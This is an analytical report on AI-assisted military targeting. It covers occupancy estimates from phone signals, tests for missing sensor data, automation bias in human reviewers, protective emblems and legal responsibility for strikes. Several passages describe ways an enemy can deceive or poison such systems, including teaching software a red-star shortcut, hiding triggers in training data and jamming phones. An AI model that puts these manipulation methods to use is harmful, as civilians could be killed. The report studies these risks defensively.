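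Armies rarely know who was inside a building in a war zone, so they could start testing with their own barracks and family housing, where they know who is there. One test needs no occupancy records. Testers delete every cue about occupancy from the system's input, and the system must then answer "unknown" and fails if it answers "empty".

*Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022), written for a US Army series, recommends testing systems against known attacks before deployment to measure their robustness numerically. It also describes how an enemy who expects to be photographed could paint a red star on all its armoured vehicles, so that the other side's software learns to look for stars. When war comes, the enemy leaves the stars off its own vehicles and can paint them on civilian ones. The software will still score well in testing if the test images come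 from the same collection as the training images. Testers could expose the fault by deleting the star from the test images, but they would first have to suspect that the software relied on it.

The general weakness of such tests is that they cover only the signal losses that testers imagined, in places that resemble the recordings. The British technology trade body techUK notes that government systems often behave differently in use than in controlled tests, as inputs and circumstances change.

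### Counting casualties afterwards

The last defence is to check the estimate after a strike, when people may already have died. Investigators find out how many civilians were in the buildings the military hit, compare that number with the estimate, and correct the method if the estimate was wrong.

Investigating a few cases can be enough to show that occupancy estimates are wrong. Suppose the software gave each of ten buildings a 7 per cent chance of being occupied, and investigators later found that four were. If the estimates were right and the buildings were independent of each other, four or more would be occupied only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Ten honest investigations could therefore have shown within days that a method like the Gaza phone count was badly flawed.

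The investigators would have to examine every strike or a random sample. If they examine only strikes that drew complaints, the sample will contain too many that killed people, which will make the results look worse than they are. They may also miss families buried under rubble if they examine only the sites they can reach.

Near misses would provide the same information without the deaths. When a second look finds people in a building that the software had marked as empty, the military can learn from the error. A US Senate draft law would create a repository for system failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Hudson goes further, proposing that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend the system in similar missions until an independent review has examined its data and the approval process. That would stop one mistaken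 assumption from being repeated in hundreds of strikes, though it would also give an adversary another reason to provoke such harm.

### What a human reviewer can see

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, gives reason to doubt that a person approving a strike will notice a missing signal. Yet militaries usually answer worries about these systems by saying that a person approves every strike.

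In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated cockpit. They all had the same working instruments, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed about 3 per cent.

In a follow-up a year later, training people about automation bias made them less likely to obey a wrong instruction from the machine. It did not make them better at noticing what the machine had left out, and pairs missed as much as people working alone. That is discouraging for cases where a system fails to mention civilians. The participants were not officers deciding on a strike, who might take more care but might also have less time.

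People's experience with AI seems to affect how much they rely on it. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more.

The students in the cockpit could at least have looked at the instruments, but a reviewer who gets only the fused result has no underlying readings to check. "Seven per cent chance of occupation" may come from a working receiver that found no phones or from a receiver that was cut off, and the screen looks the same in both cases. More care or training will not help the reviewer tell them apart, because the screen does not show whether the receiver was working.

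Someone who copies data from a feed by hand has a chance to notice that the feed is blank, but the trend is towards combining systems so that this copying is no longer needed. In March 2026, the Oregon television station KTVZ reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had praised Maven for replacing work in which people moved detections by hand between "about eight or nine systems". The manual process was slow and surely caused errors of its own.

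A better display would list each source, the time of its last valid reading and the result of its channel check. For the silent district, it might show that the masts went down at 21:01, that the phone count is therefore invalid, and that a drone has since found people in 12 of 40 buildings. It could also show how much the estimate would change without each source. A reviewer could take this in within a minute, but may not have that long. Just Security reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what they could process before Maven. One reviewer working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds per target. Twenty would have had about 29 minutes, but the actual number of reviewers is not public.

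Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A bipartisan House bill from July would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source (Axios, 2026, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*). This is sensible, but to protect civilians the second source must fail for different reasons than the first, whether or not it uses AI. An analyst who checks Maven's answer by hand against the same outdated database, or the same dead phone network, will confirm the error.

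### What the testing rules require in 2026

NATO's rules are the most general. Its AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits them to test AI's safety, security and robustness for defined uses throughout its life. NATO leaves much of the certification to national procedures.

Britain's main policy on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936. In its guidance for industry, which the law firm Burges Salmon summarises, the ministry asks suppliers for evidence about the whole system, not only the model's scores, and treats assurance as a cycle that continues through deployment and monitoring. Looking at the whole system suits this problem because a model can pass its tests while the software around it turns "no data" into zero.

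The central US document is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be robust enough to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures. A system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Senior officials must also approve certain systems. By law, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it waives the directive, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. But the directive covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it doesn't apply to a program that estimates how many people are in a house and leaves the attack to a pilot.

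On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews afterwards, as DefenseScoop reported in *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether a new version is in force. The memorandum also requires security and reliability tests, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, while pressing the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

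The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill comes closest to the defences described here. It would require systems to give their operators adequate monitoring data and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Liang reported in the summer that the House version was much less specific and that the Senate text might not become law.

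As far as public documents show, none of these policies requires a test in which civilians are present and the cues to their presence disappear. The policies also focus on the machine more than on the people using it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests reveal little about how people use AI under time pressure and within a chain of command, or about how they tend to over-rely on it and lose their own skills. A proper trial would put officers in front of the real display, cut off a sensor without telling them, and record how many notice. It would need staff and money, and the administration's latest budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds.

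## Could protected people and places send a signal of their own?

Phone signals are a by-product of daily life, so an army that counts them has to guess what their absence means. A hospital or an aid convoy could instead send a deliberate signal that a weapon can receive and verify. This could prevent some mistaken attacks on them. But most civilians will never have such a signal, and they would be worse off if software came to treat everything without one as a possible target.

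### Why many sensors miss a red cross

The red cross became a protective emblem in 1864, under the first Geneva Convention. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, explain that its shape is simple partly so that people can reproduce it quickly with whatever they have in a war. Both advise the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). By the 1970s, the ICRC had concluded that a visual emblem was no longer enough. A 1977 treaty set out rules for light and radio signals, which some medical ships and aircraft now use alongside the emblem.

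On land, the emblem still depends mostly on somebody seeing its colours, which is hard in infrared, in dust or darkness, or at low resolution. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) shows two British armoured vehicles of the same model, one used by engineers and the other by medics, with little more than small painted emblems to tell them apart.

Some weapons have no operator who could look for an emblem. The SMArt 155 artillery shell searches an area with a radius of about 150 metres and checks the shape, material and temperature of what it finds. If two of the three match a target's, it attacks without human confirmation. A painted cross changes none of these properties, so an armoured ambulance built like a fighting vehicle could match on all three.

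Software can often find the emblem where a camera can see it. In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) ran a standard object detector on video of a mobile military hospital, and it detected the red crosses on tents and trucks. They give no error rate, and the demonstration does not cover infrared.

### An emblem across several frequencies

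Hinck and his colleagues, who work for the German armed forces' university and staff college in Hamburg, first set out a remedy in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023). A hospital would transmit signals that weapons' existing types of sensor could detect. In the more detailed 2024 version, the check has five steps:

1. The hospital constantly broadcasts a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
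2. An approaching weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is relative to the hospital.
3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected site is registered at that position and whether the code is genuine.
4. If both are confirmed, the weapon sends a radio signal to an electronic tag at the hospital.
5. The tag replies, and the weapon abandons the attack and leaves the area.

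The radar signal could carry up to about 100 kilometres, while the best radio tags reach about two. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers two kilometres in eight seconds, and one flying at five times the speed of sound takes just over one second. The last two steps would leave a fast missile almost no time to turn away.

The broadcast, the database link and the tag must all work. If each works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three work 86 per cent of the time, so about one weapon in seven would not get full confirmation. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a human could decide unclear cases. That would work for a drone with an operator, but not for a shell with no data link.

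The weapon checks the database only after it receives a broadcast. A hospital whose generator has failed sends no broadcast, so the weapon never looks it up, even if the database lists it. Planners could avoid this by checking every target's position against the database before launch.

The proposal remains a design, and neither paper reports a trial. States would have to agree on it, fit receivers to new weapons, and retrofit or retire old ones. According to Just Security, the technical hurdles to widespread adoption are high.

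### Tagging weapons instead of medics

Medics and ambulances move, so a database of fixed positions cannot cover them, and a medic cannot carry a radar beacon. For these cases, Hinck and colleagues suggest putting a radio tag on every handheld weapon instead of marking the people to be protected. An attacking system would then treat anyone without a tag as protected by default.

Suppose an area contains 50 armed fighters, 30 medics and 920 other civilians, and one tag in ten fails. The table compares tagging the medics with tagging the weapons.

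| | Medics carry tags | Weapons carry tags |
|---|---|---|
| What silence means | Not protected | Protected |
| Who is silent when all tags work | 50 fighters and 920 civilians | 30 medics and 920 civilians |
| Effect of failed tags | 3 medics lose protection | 5 fighters gain protection |
| Who bears the risk of a failure | Medics and their patients | Troops facing the fighters |
| How a fighter can cheat | Fake a tag | Remove a tag |

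Tagging the weapons is much safer for civilians, who are protected without having to carry or do anything. But it is also much easier to defeat, because a fighter can gain protection by removing the tag. An army would probably stop trusting the system after the first ambush by untagged fighters.

Armies would also worry that the enemy could track their soldiers by the tags. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that tags would make soldiers much easier to find, given the other methods available. A harder problem is that every manufacturer would have to take part and every existing weapon would have to be retrofitted, and an armed group with smuggled rifles has no reason to add tags to them.

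A tag also would not show whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The researchers suggest that software could learn to detect this from the tag's movements, an idea they take from a system that raises an alarm when elderly people move unusually at home. Someone could also plant a weapon tag in a house to make the family inside look armed.

Whichever group carries the tags, the designers must decide how the system should treat a missing signal, and that decision determines who may die when a tag fails. The Patriot system treated a missing reply as evidence that the Tornado was hostile. A safer rule for protective marks is to treat a valid mark as a strong reason not to attack and a missing mark as no evidence either way. The attacker would still need positive evidence that the target is military.

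### The digital emblem is for computers

The ICRC is developing a digital emblem to mark computer systems, such as a hospital's servers, so that military hackers know to leave them alone. The emblem would not identify the hospital building to a drone. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organisation began studying the idea with research institutions in 2020 and later chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem.

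The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules, is responsible for the technical standard. The work started late because participants disagreed about who should be allowed to carry the emblem, Ermert reported in *DIEM*. A working group began in July 2025. Its charter, IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, limits the first version to systems with an internet domain name. An attacker would look up the name in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, and find the emblem there. The initial scope excludes marks that a device reads at close range, such as QR codes or Bluetooth signals.

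The group must produce a list of requirements, then an architecture, then the protocol. It had planned to call for final comments on the requirements in November 2025, but they were still in draft in July 2026. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, opened two related work items in December 2025, according to ITU-T's *Reply to LS on initiation of two new work items*. Once the standards are ready, states will still have to decide how to bring the emblem into international law.

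*Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the owner of a marked system must not be able to detect that somebody is checking its emblem. Otherwise attackers would avoid checking, for fear of revealing their plans, and owners could use the emblem as an alarm. This requirement also matters for physical sites. The Hamburg scheme breaks it, because the weapon signals the site before striking. Hinck and his colleagues see the early warning as a benefit, since it might give people up to 30 seconds to start leaving. But it would also warn the defenders of an ammunition store that had a stolen tag, so an army might refuse to send the signal.

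Owners must also be able to remove the emblem without leaving a trace, because displaying it can make an attack more likely. A hospital might therefore remove its emblem for safety, so an attacker who finds no emblem cannot conclude that the system is unprotected.

Secret checking makes violations harder to prove. An investigator could show that the emblem was available at the time of an attack, but proving that the attacker had looked it up would require a record of the check. Fainchtein and colleagues say such a record is incompatible with keeping checks undetectable.

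### Telling armies where aid workers are

Aid organisations already use a simpler method, giving armed forces their locations in advance. Bebbington, Fang-Horvath and colleagues (2022), in *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction*, counted 11 emergencies in which the UN's humanitarian office or USAID, the US foreign aid agency, managed such a system. They found little evidence-based research on how well these systems work.

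One aid worker told a researcher writing for GISF, a network of aid organisations concerned with security, that notification "probably saved some humanitarian lives". This is plausible but hard to test, because prevented attacks leave no record, while failures such as the World Central Kitchen strikes become news. Devitt and colleagues recount that the Saudi-led coalition mistakenly bombed some hospitals in Yemen that had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent. Most attacks on hospitals there were short-notice strikes, which leave little time to check a list.

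CNA reported in 2023 that procedures differed from one war to the next and that aid groups had little idea who received their information. USAID was then developing a replacement, the Human Security Information System (HSIS). Organisations would have entered and updated their own locations in a standard format that military systems could import directly. The system would also have covered critical infrastructure, medical facilities and heritage sites. It was to use a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, to show afterwards who had reported what. Stanford Law School's page *Humanitarian Notification Systems* describes a prototype with similar aims and a guidebook that the school's team submitted to USAID in January 2023.

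HSIS appears to have lost its sponsor before it came into wide use. When the Trump administration moved to close USAID in 2025, the agency's existing channel to the Pentagon shut down. That channel had typically passed on hundreds of notifications a month about Yemen alone, according to Gulf News' *USAID shutdown imperils humanitarian convoys in conflict zones*. Neither the State Department nor the Pentagon answered questions about the closure. There seems to be no public account of what happened to HSIS itself or of another agency taking it over.

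### A network that compares reports

Devitt and colleagues propose a network called PAUSE that would combine several of these ideas. Hospitals, aid groups, armed forces and civilians would send messages in a common format called Whiteflag, and a blockchain would store them. Software would compare the messages with satellite images, drone video and other sources, giving more weight to sources with a good record. It would also group similar sources so that ten copies of one rumour would not count as ten reports.

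The network would still have a report of a hospital if someone hid the building's red crosses from a drone's camera. If soldiers painted a red cross on a tank, the software could detect the tank's shape and find no known aid vehicle nearby.

However, one check proposed for the tank is whether it lacks an official Red Cross beacon. A real ambulance with a dead battery would fail that check too. The tank's shape and the troops around it are much better evidence, because neither depends on an ambulance's transmitter working.

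PAUSE is a concept, and much of it does not exist. Testers have rated Whiteflag at level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which means it works but needs further trials before use in the field. One of the paper's co-authors helped develop Whiteflag.

### Forgery, jamming, power cuts and tracking

The table compares the designs against four ways a protective signal can fail. It assumes each design works as its developers intend.

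| Design | Forgery | Jamming | Loss of power | Use to find people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emblem across frequencies | Signed codes make it harder | Hides the hospital's mark | Silences the radar beacon | Beacon reveals the site |
| Tagged weapons | A planted tag makes civilians look armed | Makes fighters look protected | Disables tags that need batteries | Tags reveal soldiers |
| Digital emblem | Signed records make it harder | Matters only if it blocks the lookup | Record can stay online elsewhere | Reveals protected systems, but owners can remove it |
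| Notification list | Somebody must verify entries | No effect on a list already loaded | Existing entries remain | Gives locations to armed forces |
| PAUSE | Other sources may expose it | Delays new reports | Delays new reports | Encryption limits who can read reports |

Engineers have better tools against forgery than against the other failures. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, which a trusted authority signs and can later revoke. Hinck and colleagues want to use similar certificates for emblems. A website certificate takes up one or two kilobytes, but the simplest radio tags hold only about one, so an emblem's certificate would need to be smaller to fit on them.

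The proposals differ on who should be in charge. The Hamburg team prefers a central authority such as the ICRC, which could revoke every emblem that an offending side uses. But that would also remove the emblems from hospitals that had done nothing wrong. D'Cunha and Vignati insist that no central body should control the digital emblem, so that each competent authority can decide when and where to display it.

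A certificate shows who issued a mark, but not whether somebody has since moved weapons into the building. Misuse of an electronic mark is also hard to document, because nobody can photograph the mark. A drone might turn away from a target without its operators learning why. Because an electronic mark could stop an attack automatically, an enemy would have more to gain from faking one than from painting a red cross.

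Jamming and power cuts most disrupt marks that a hospital has to transmit. Simple radio tags need no battery because they draw energy from the signal that reads them, but they work only at short range. Hinck and colleagues also suggest setting up field hospitals in the shape of a cross with fixed dimensions. Missiles that navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map could recognise the shape without any signal from the hospital, though this would not help a clinic in a basement.

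A stored list of protected sites survives jamming and power cuts, which makes it the best backup for a beacon. But it can be out of date, or missing from the aircraft, as it was at Kunduz. A beacon can show that a hospital has moved since the list was made. The two fail for different reasons, so an attacker should hold fire if either indicates protection, at least until somebody has resolved the discrepancy.

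The danger of revealing people depends on how well known their location already is. Broadcasting a position reveals little about a large city hospital but a lot about a hidden clinic or an ambulance near the front. The Hamburg team therefore recommends short-range tags or visual emblems for mobile units. Devitt and her colleagues suggest making civilians' reports anonymous, because sending one could endanger the sender. A permanent record adds another risk, because if an encryption key leaks, an enemy could read where people have been sheltering for months.

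No mark will deter a force that attacks hospitals on purpose. Gulf News reports that aid groups fear some militaries ignore notifications or use them to choose targets. The Hamburg team cites the hospital in al-Atareb, Syria, which was attacked in 2021 although its coordinates had been shared. This case does not show that the attackers used the coordinates to find the hospital. Protective signals are most useful with armies that try to avoid hospitals but sometimes hit them by mistake.

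### People without a mark

Even if every hospital had a perfect emblem, the lack of one would be almost no evidence that a building is military. Suppose a district has 300 buildings, of which 10 are military, 5 are marked hospitals and 285 are homes. A building chosen at random has a 3.3 per cent chance of being military. Learning that it has no emblem raises that chance to only 3.4 per cent, because the homes have none either.

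Software could still learn to give a missing emblem too much weight, particularly if its training images of civilian sites mostly showed marked hospitals and aid convoys. Part of Hinck and colleagues' proposal avoids this by putting the burden on the attacker, whose system would have to identify combatants and exclude everybody else, including people who are wounded or surrendering. It would judge this partly from posture, using examples from real footage, video games and films. The researchers concede that fighters could learn to imitate the postures the software treats as signs of protection.

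Devitt and colleagues favour software that can rule out attacks but not approve them. In trials, a detector recognised a person with a white flag, another with hands behind their head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. If the software misses a protected person, the human decision stands as it would have without it. The main risk is that operators come to treat the absence of a warning as permission to attack.

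A proposal in Just Security would have the Pentagon's test office fail any targeting software that recommends a strike on a site with a protective emblem. Testers could then delete the emblem from the same images and run the software again. The software might no longer rule the site out as a target, but it should not recommend a strike unless there is separate evidence of military use.

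## Who is legally responsible when a false picture leads to civilian deaths?

Under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, a commander's responsibility depends mostly on what they knew and did before a strike, not on how many people died. A sensor failure can therefore excuse a strike that kills civilians, but only if the commander had no good reason to expect the failure. An enemy that caused the failure on purpose may also be responsible, though lawyers disagree about when.

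### The rules

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The table puts its relevant rules in plain words.

| Rule | What it requires | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects | 48, 51, 52 |
| Presumption in doubt | If in doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and assume that a house, school or place of worship has no military use | 50, 52 |
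| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | 51, 57 |
| Feasible precautions | Do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low | 57 |
| Constant care | Take care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks | 57 |
| Defender's duties | As far as feasible, move civilians away from military targets, keep those targets out of crowded areas, and protect civilians from other dangers of military operations | 58 |
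| Human shields | Do not use the presence of civilians to protect military targets | 51 |
| Perfidy | Do not kill, injure or capture enemies by tricking them into believing that the law protects you | 37 |

Under the presumption of civilian status, a commander who doubts whether a man is a fighter must treat him as a civilian. But no article requires a commander to presume that a building is occupied when its occupancy is in doubt. A system that assumes civilians are present whenever its result is "unknown" would therefore do more than the presumption requires, though commanders may need such a system to meet their other duties.

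More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, so the treaty's rules bind them only if they are also customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they consider them legally binding. Distinction, proportionality and the ban on human shields are customary law. The treaty's rule against perfidy is generally thought to be customary law too (Price, 2020, Harvard National Security Journal).

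Precautions are more disputed. The United States and Israel accept a duty to take feasible precautions, but Just Security points out that their definitions omit the word "all" and do not mention constant care. The ICRC considers both requirements part of customary law. The US Defense Department long denied that customary law includes the presumption of civilian status, but added a version of it to its Law of War Manual in 2023.

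A state can be responsible for a careless attack that breaches these rules, but an individual generally commits a war crime only by acting with intent or knowledge. An officer who sincerely but carelessly trusted a phone count might therefore put his country in breach without committing a war crime himself.

### Is it lawful to rely on a signal known to fail?

Just Security uses the term "statistical proportionality" for the Israeli practice of estimating how many people were in a house from phone use across the surrounding district. It argues the practice broke the law both before and after strikes.

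The argument is that an army must collect whatever information it reasonably can before a strike. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN's war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system". An army can fail in this duty through negligence or wilful ignorance as well as by design. Israel's Supreme Court, ruling on targeted killings, similarly required information that had been "most thoroughly verified". An Israeli commission examined the 2002 assassination of the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh, which also killed 14 bystanders. It found that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put proper resources into estimating the harm.

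Israel would probably argue that nothing better was feasible, and Just Security accepts that this defence may hold for some strikes, perhaps many. But the duty applies to each strike, so Just Security argues that a general permission to skip available checks cannot be lawful. This is a strong argument against the policy, but to show that a particular strike was unlawful, a court would still need to know what the officers could have done at the time, for example whether a drone was free.

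The treaty's duty to verify concerns whether the target is military, not how many other people are nearby. An officer who has confirmed that a Hamas commander is at home could also argue in his defence that he has verified his target, however unreliable the phone count is. This defence is weak, because he must also judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and he can't do that without a reasonable estimate.

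Suppose a house holds ten people whenever it is occupied. If a silent house has a 7 per cent chance of being occupied, as in the earlier example with a working phone network, the expected number of people inside is 0.7. If the network is down and the chance is 60 per cent, it is 6. The treaty does not prescribe this calculation, and a commander might reasonably give more weight to the worst case. But a commander who knows that the network is down cannot honestly give 0.7 as the expected number of people inside.

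Relying on a proxy cue, such as a phone count, is not unlawful in itself. It becomes hard to defend once a commander knows, or should know, that the cue has failed and that a better check is available. In Gaza, phone companies announced major outages, and American officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model starting in November 2023. A strike based on a phone count would be easier to defend in the first weeks of the war than after those warnings.

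Just Security makes a weaker argument that the Israeli military breached the duty of constant care by rarely counting the dead after strikes. It concedes that no treaty clearly requires such reviews and that current practice does not amount to customary law. Eighty-eight states have endorsed a declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas that calls for data on civilian casualties, but it is not binding. Israel's definition of precautions also leaves out constant care. The lack of reviews could still be used as evidence against Israel, because an army that did not check its estimates will struggle to show that it had good reason to trust them.

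### Must a commander plan for enemy interference?

In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), Maxime Nijs of Ghent University imagines an army firing GPS-guided drones at an enemy headquarters. The enemy jams GPS over a wide area, and one drone veers off and hits a block of flats.

Nijs argues that the army launching the drones must take into account any jamming it knew or should have known about. Jamming makes the strike less likely to succeed, which lowers the military advantage and so the amount of civilian harm the army may accept. But in his view the army need not count deaths that the jamming itself may cause, because those are attributable to the other side. He compares them to deaths from falling debris when air defences shoot a drone down.

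This exemption does not fit a building that the enemy has made to look empty. The jammed drone hit something its owner had not chosen, whereas a bomb dropped on the building lands where the commander aimed it. Nijs cites the view that attackers must count civilian harm that a third party helped cause if it results from the physical effects of the attack itself. He doesn't discuss hidden civilians, but by that test a commander would have to count the people in the building even though the enemy had hidden them.

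The duty of constant care may also require an army to make its weapons robust against known interference, for example by giving drones a second navigation system. Nijs suggests that if an army knows about the jamming and takes no feasible steps against it, its attack might even be indiscriminate. For a phone count, the equivalent step would be to check that the channel is working.

In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) limits this duty to interference that the system's owner could foresee and identify. The duty may not cover a pattern invisible to the human eye, but it would usually cover a jammed phone network, because the channel checks described earlier can reveal the jamming. A commander would have a better excuse if a militia had quietly collected the phones in one house.

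### When does the deceiver become an attacker?

Suppose an army called Red holds a town, and its enemy, Blue, uses a targeting system that counts phones. Red jams phones in a district where 3,000 people live and Red keeps an ammunition store. Blue's system shows the district as empty, a Blue officer approves a strike on the store, and 40 residents die.

Red's responsibility depends largely on whether the jamming was itself an attack, which the treaty defines as an act of violence against the adversary. If it was, Red had to weigh the expected civilian deaths and take every feasible precaution to reduce them. If it was not, Red had only the more general duty of constant care and the duties of a defender, which do not include proportionality.

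Jamming phones may count as an attack even though it injures nobody directly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats an operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause injury, death or damage.

#### Kwik's test of knowledge and intent

Kwik applies similar reasoning to countermeasures against AI and sorts them by what the deceiver wants and knows. His examples mostly involve altered objects and corrupted training data, so applying his scheme to jammed phones is an inference.

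Kwik uses "false negative" for tricks that stop a system from recognising soldiers. These tricks usually make the system less violent, so they are hard to classify as attacks. Red's jamming also causes a missed detection, but Blue's system misses civilians, which makes a strike more likely. The jamming's effects are therefore closer to those of Kwik's "false positives", which lead a system to fire at the wrong people.

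If Red wants the residents to die, perhaps to discredit Blue, the jamming is an attack on civilians and possibly a war crime. If Red only wants to hide its own troops' phones but foresees that Blue will probably bomb the inhabited district, the jamming is still an attack. Red must consider whether the likely deaths are excessive and must reduce the risk, for instance by evacuating residents first.

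If Red does not know that Blue counts phones, it probably can't foresee the strike, and the jamming is not an attack. Timing matters too. Kwik considers the harm too remote when someone corrupts a system that its owner may or may not use a month later. Jamming a district while Blue's bombers are active is much easier to connect to a strike.

#### Boothby's parry and Nijs's reply

William Boothby, a main contributor to the *Tallinn Manual*, takes a narrower view, which both Kwik and Nijs describe. He calls it a "parry" when a defender turns an enemy's violence away from its intended object without choosing what it hits instead. In his view, a defender who parries has not taken over the weapon and so does not become the attacker.

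The *Oslo Manual* (2020), another expert text, makes a similar distinction. A hacker who interferes with a weapon takes on an attacker's responsibilities if they choose its target or intend it to strike civilians or strike indiscriminately. A hacker who only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate does not take on those responsibilities, but may still breach the duty of constant care.

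Red's jamming is not strictly a parry, because Blue's bomb hits the store it was aimed at. But Red has even less control over the bomb than someone who jams a drone has over the drone, so Boothby's reasoning suggests that Red is not the attacker unless it wanted the residents to die.

Nijs replies that an operation is an attack if physical harm is foreseeable, including incidental harm, even if the army carrying it out does not control where the weapon lands. He therefore treats jamming the drones as an attack on the drones, which are lawful targets. The army jamming them must keep the expected civilian harm proportionate, and must use another defence, such as shooting the drones down, if that is feasible and safer for civilians.

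The table applies these views to Red, although none of the writers discusses such a case.

| What Red wanted or knew | Kwik | Boothby and the *Oslo Manual* | Nijs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted residents to die | Attack on civilians | Red has an attacker's responsibilities | Attack on civilians |
| Wanted to hide its troops, foresaw the deaths | Attack, must be proportionate | Not an attack, duty of care may apply | Attack, must be proportionate |
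| Could not foresee a strike | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack |

The table makes Nijs's argument look easier to extend to phones than it is. Jamming a drone is likely to destroy an enemy weapon, while jamming phones damages nothing military. The treaty also defines an attack as violence "against the adversary", but the residents may be Red's own people. And Red's jamming led to the deaths only through a Blue officer's decision to strike.

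Kwik's article for the Lieber Institute leaves this last problem open. When an enemy misleads a decision support system, he writes, the deception is not the immediate cause of the harm, because the operator makes the decision. Responsibility may depend on whether the operator reasonably trusted the system and whether the enemy could foresee that trust. In an older parallel from the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik classes this with cases where the deceiver doesn't care who gets hit. But it happened decades before the 1977 treaty, so it offers little guidance on how a court would rule today.

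Kwik goes further than the *Oslo Manual* because the owner of a system often cannot detect a trick before people die. If the deceiver has no attacker's duties then, nobody is in a position to protect the civilians. This is a good reason for his rule when the trick cannot be detected, but a weaker one for Red's jamming, which Blue could have detected with a simple check. Even on Boothby's view, though, Red may have breached its duties as a defender by keeping ammunition in an inhabited district and jamming the residents' phones.

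On any of these views, Blue still has its own duties to civilians, because under the treaty one side's violations do not release the other. Both armies could therefore be responsible for the same 40 deaths. Possibly neither would be, if Red could not have foreseen the strike and Blue could not have discovered the jamming.

#### Proving what the deceiver intended

Boothby concedes that intent is difficult to establish. Kwik suggests inferring it from the technique. If someone hides a trigger in a system's training data and sets it off at a chosen moment, they almost certainly intended the result. Jamming phones is much weaker evidence of intent, because an army may jam the same frequencies to stop roadside bombs. Kwik also urges armies to keep records and examine their systems after an incident, since the system's owner is probably the only party able to find out what went wrong. The owner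 may not want to publish the findings if they show that a basic check would have prevented the strike.

#### Hidden civilians and human shields

Red's jamming does not fall under the ban on human shields either, because a shield works only if the enemy knows civilians are there, and Red has concealed them. Red would break the ban if it kept residents near the store to deter an attack, but that would be a separate act.

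The opposite trick, making a system report dozens of civilians who do not exist, is closer to shielding. Kwik is inclined to think this trick is lawful because it puts no real civilian in danger, though he accepts that there are reasonable arguments on both sides. He compares it to spreading a rumour that families live beside an arms depot.

### Can deceiving a machine be perfidy?

Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects somebody, with the intention of betraying that belief. Red's jamming is not perfidy, because it hides civilians and so leads the enemy to believe that nobody protected is there. Fighters may commit perfidy if they fake signs of protection, for example by wearing clothing that makes an autonomous gun classify them as civilians and then killing the troops the gun was guarding.

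The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* describes a similar case that divided its experts. An attacker sends malicious software to an officer's pacemaker, which accepts it as an update from the manufacturer, and the officer dies. Most of the experts considered this perfidy, but a minority objected that "confidence presupposes human involvement".

Price sides with the minority because the treaty refers to an adversary who believes something, and computers have no beliefs. The rules for prosecuting perfidy in US military commissions and at the International Criminal Court both require that the accused deceived "one or more persons". Price also argues that a wider rule is unnecessary because other rules already protect hospitals and civilians from cyberattacks. Kwik also prefers to require that a person be deceived, but notes that one could treat a machine as an extension of its owner's will.

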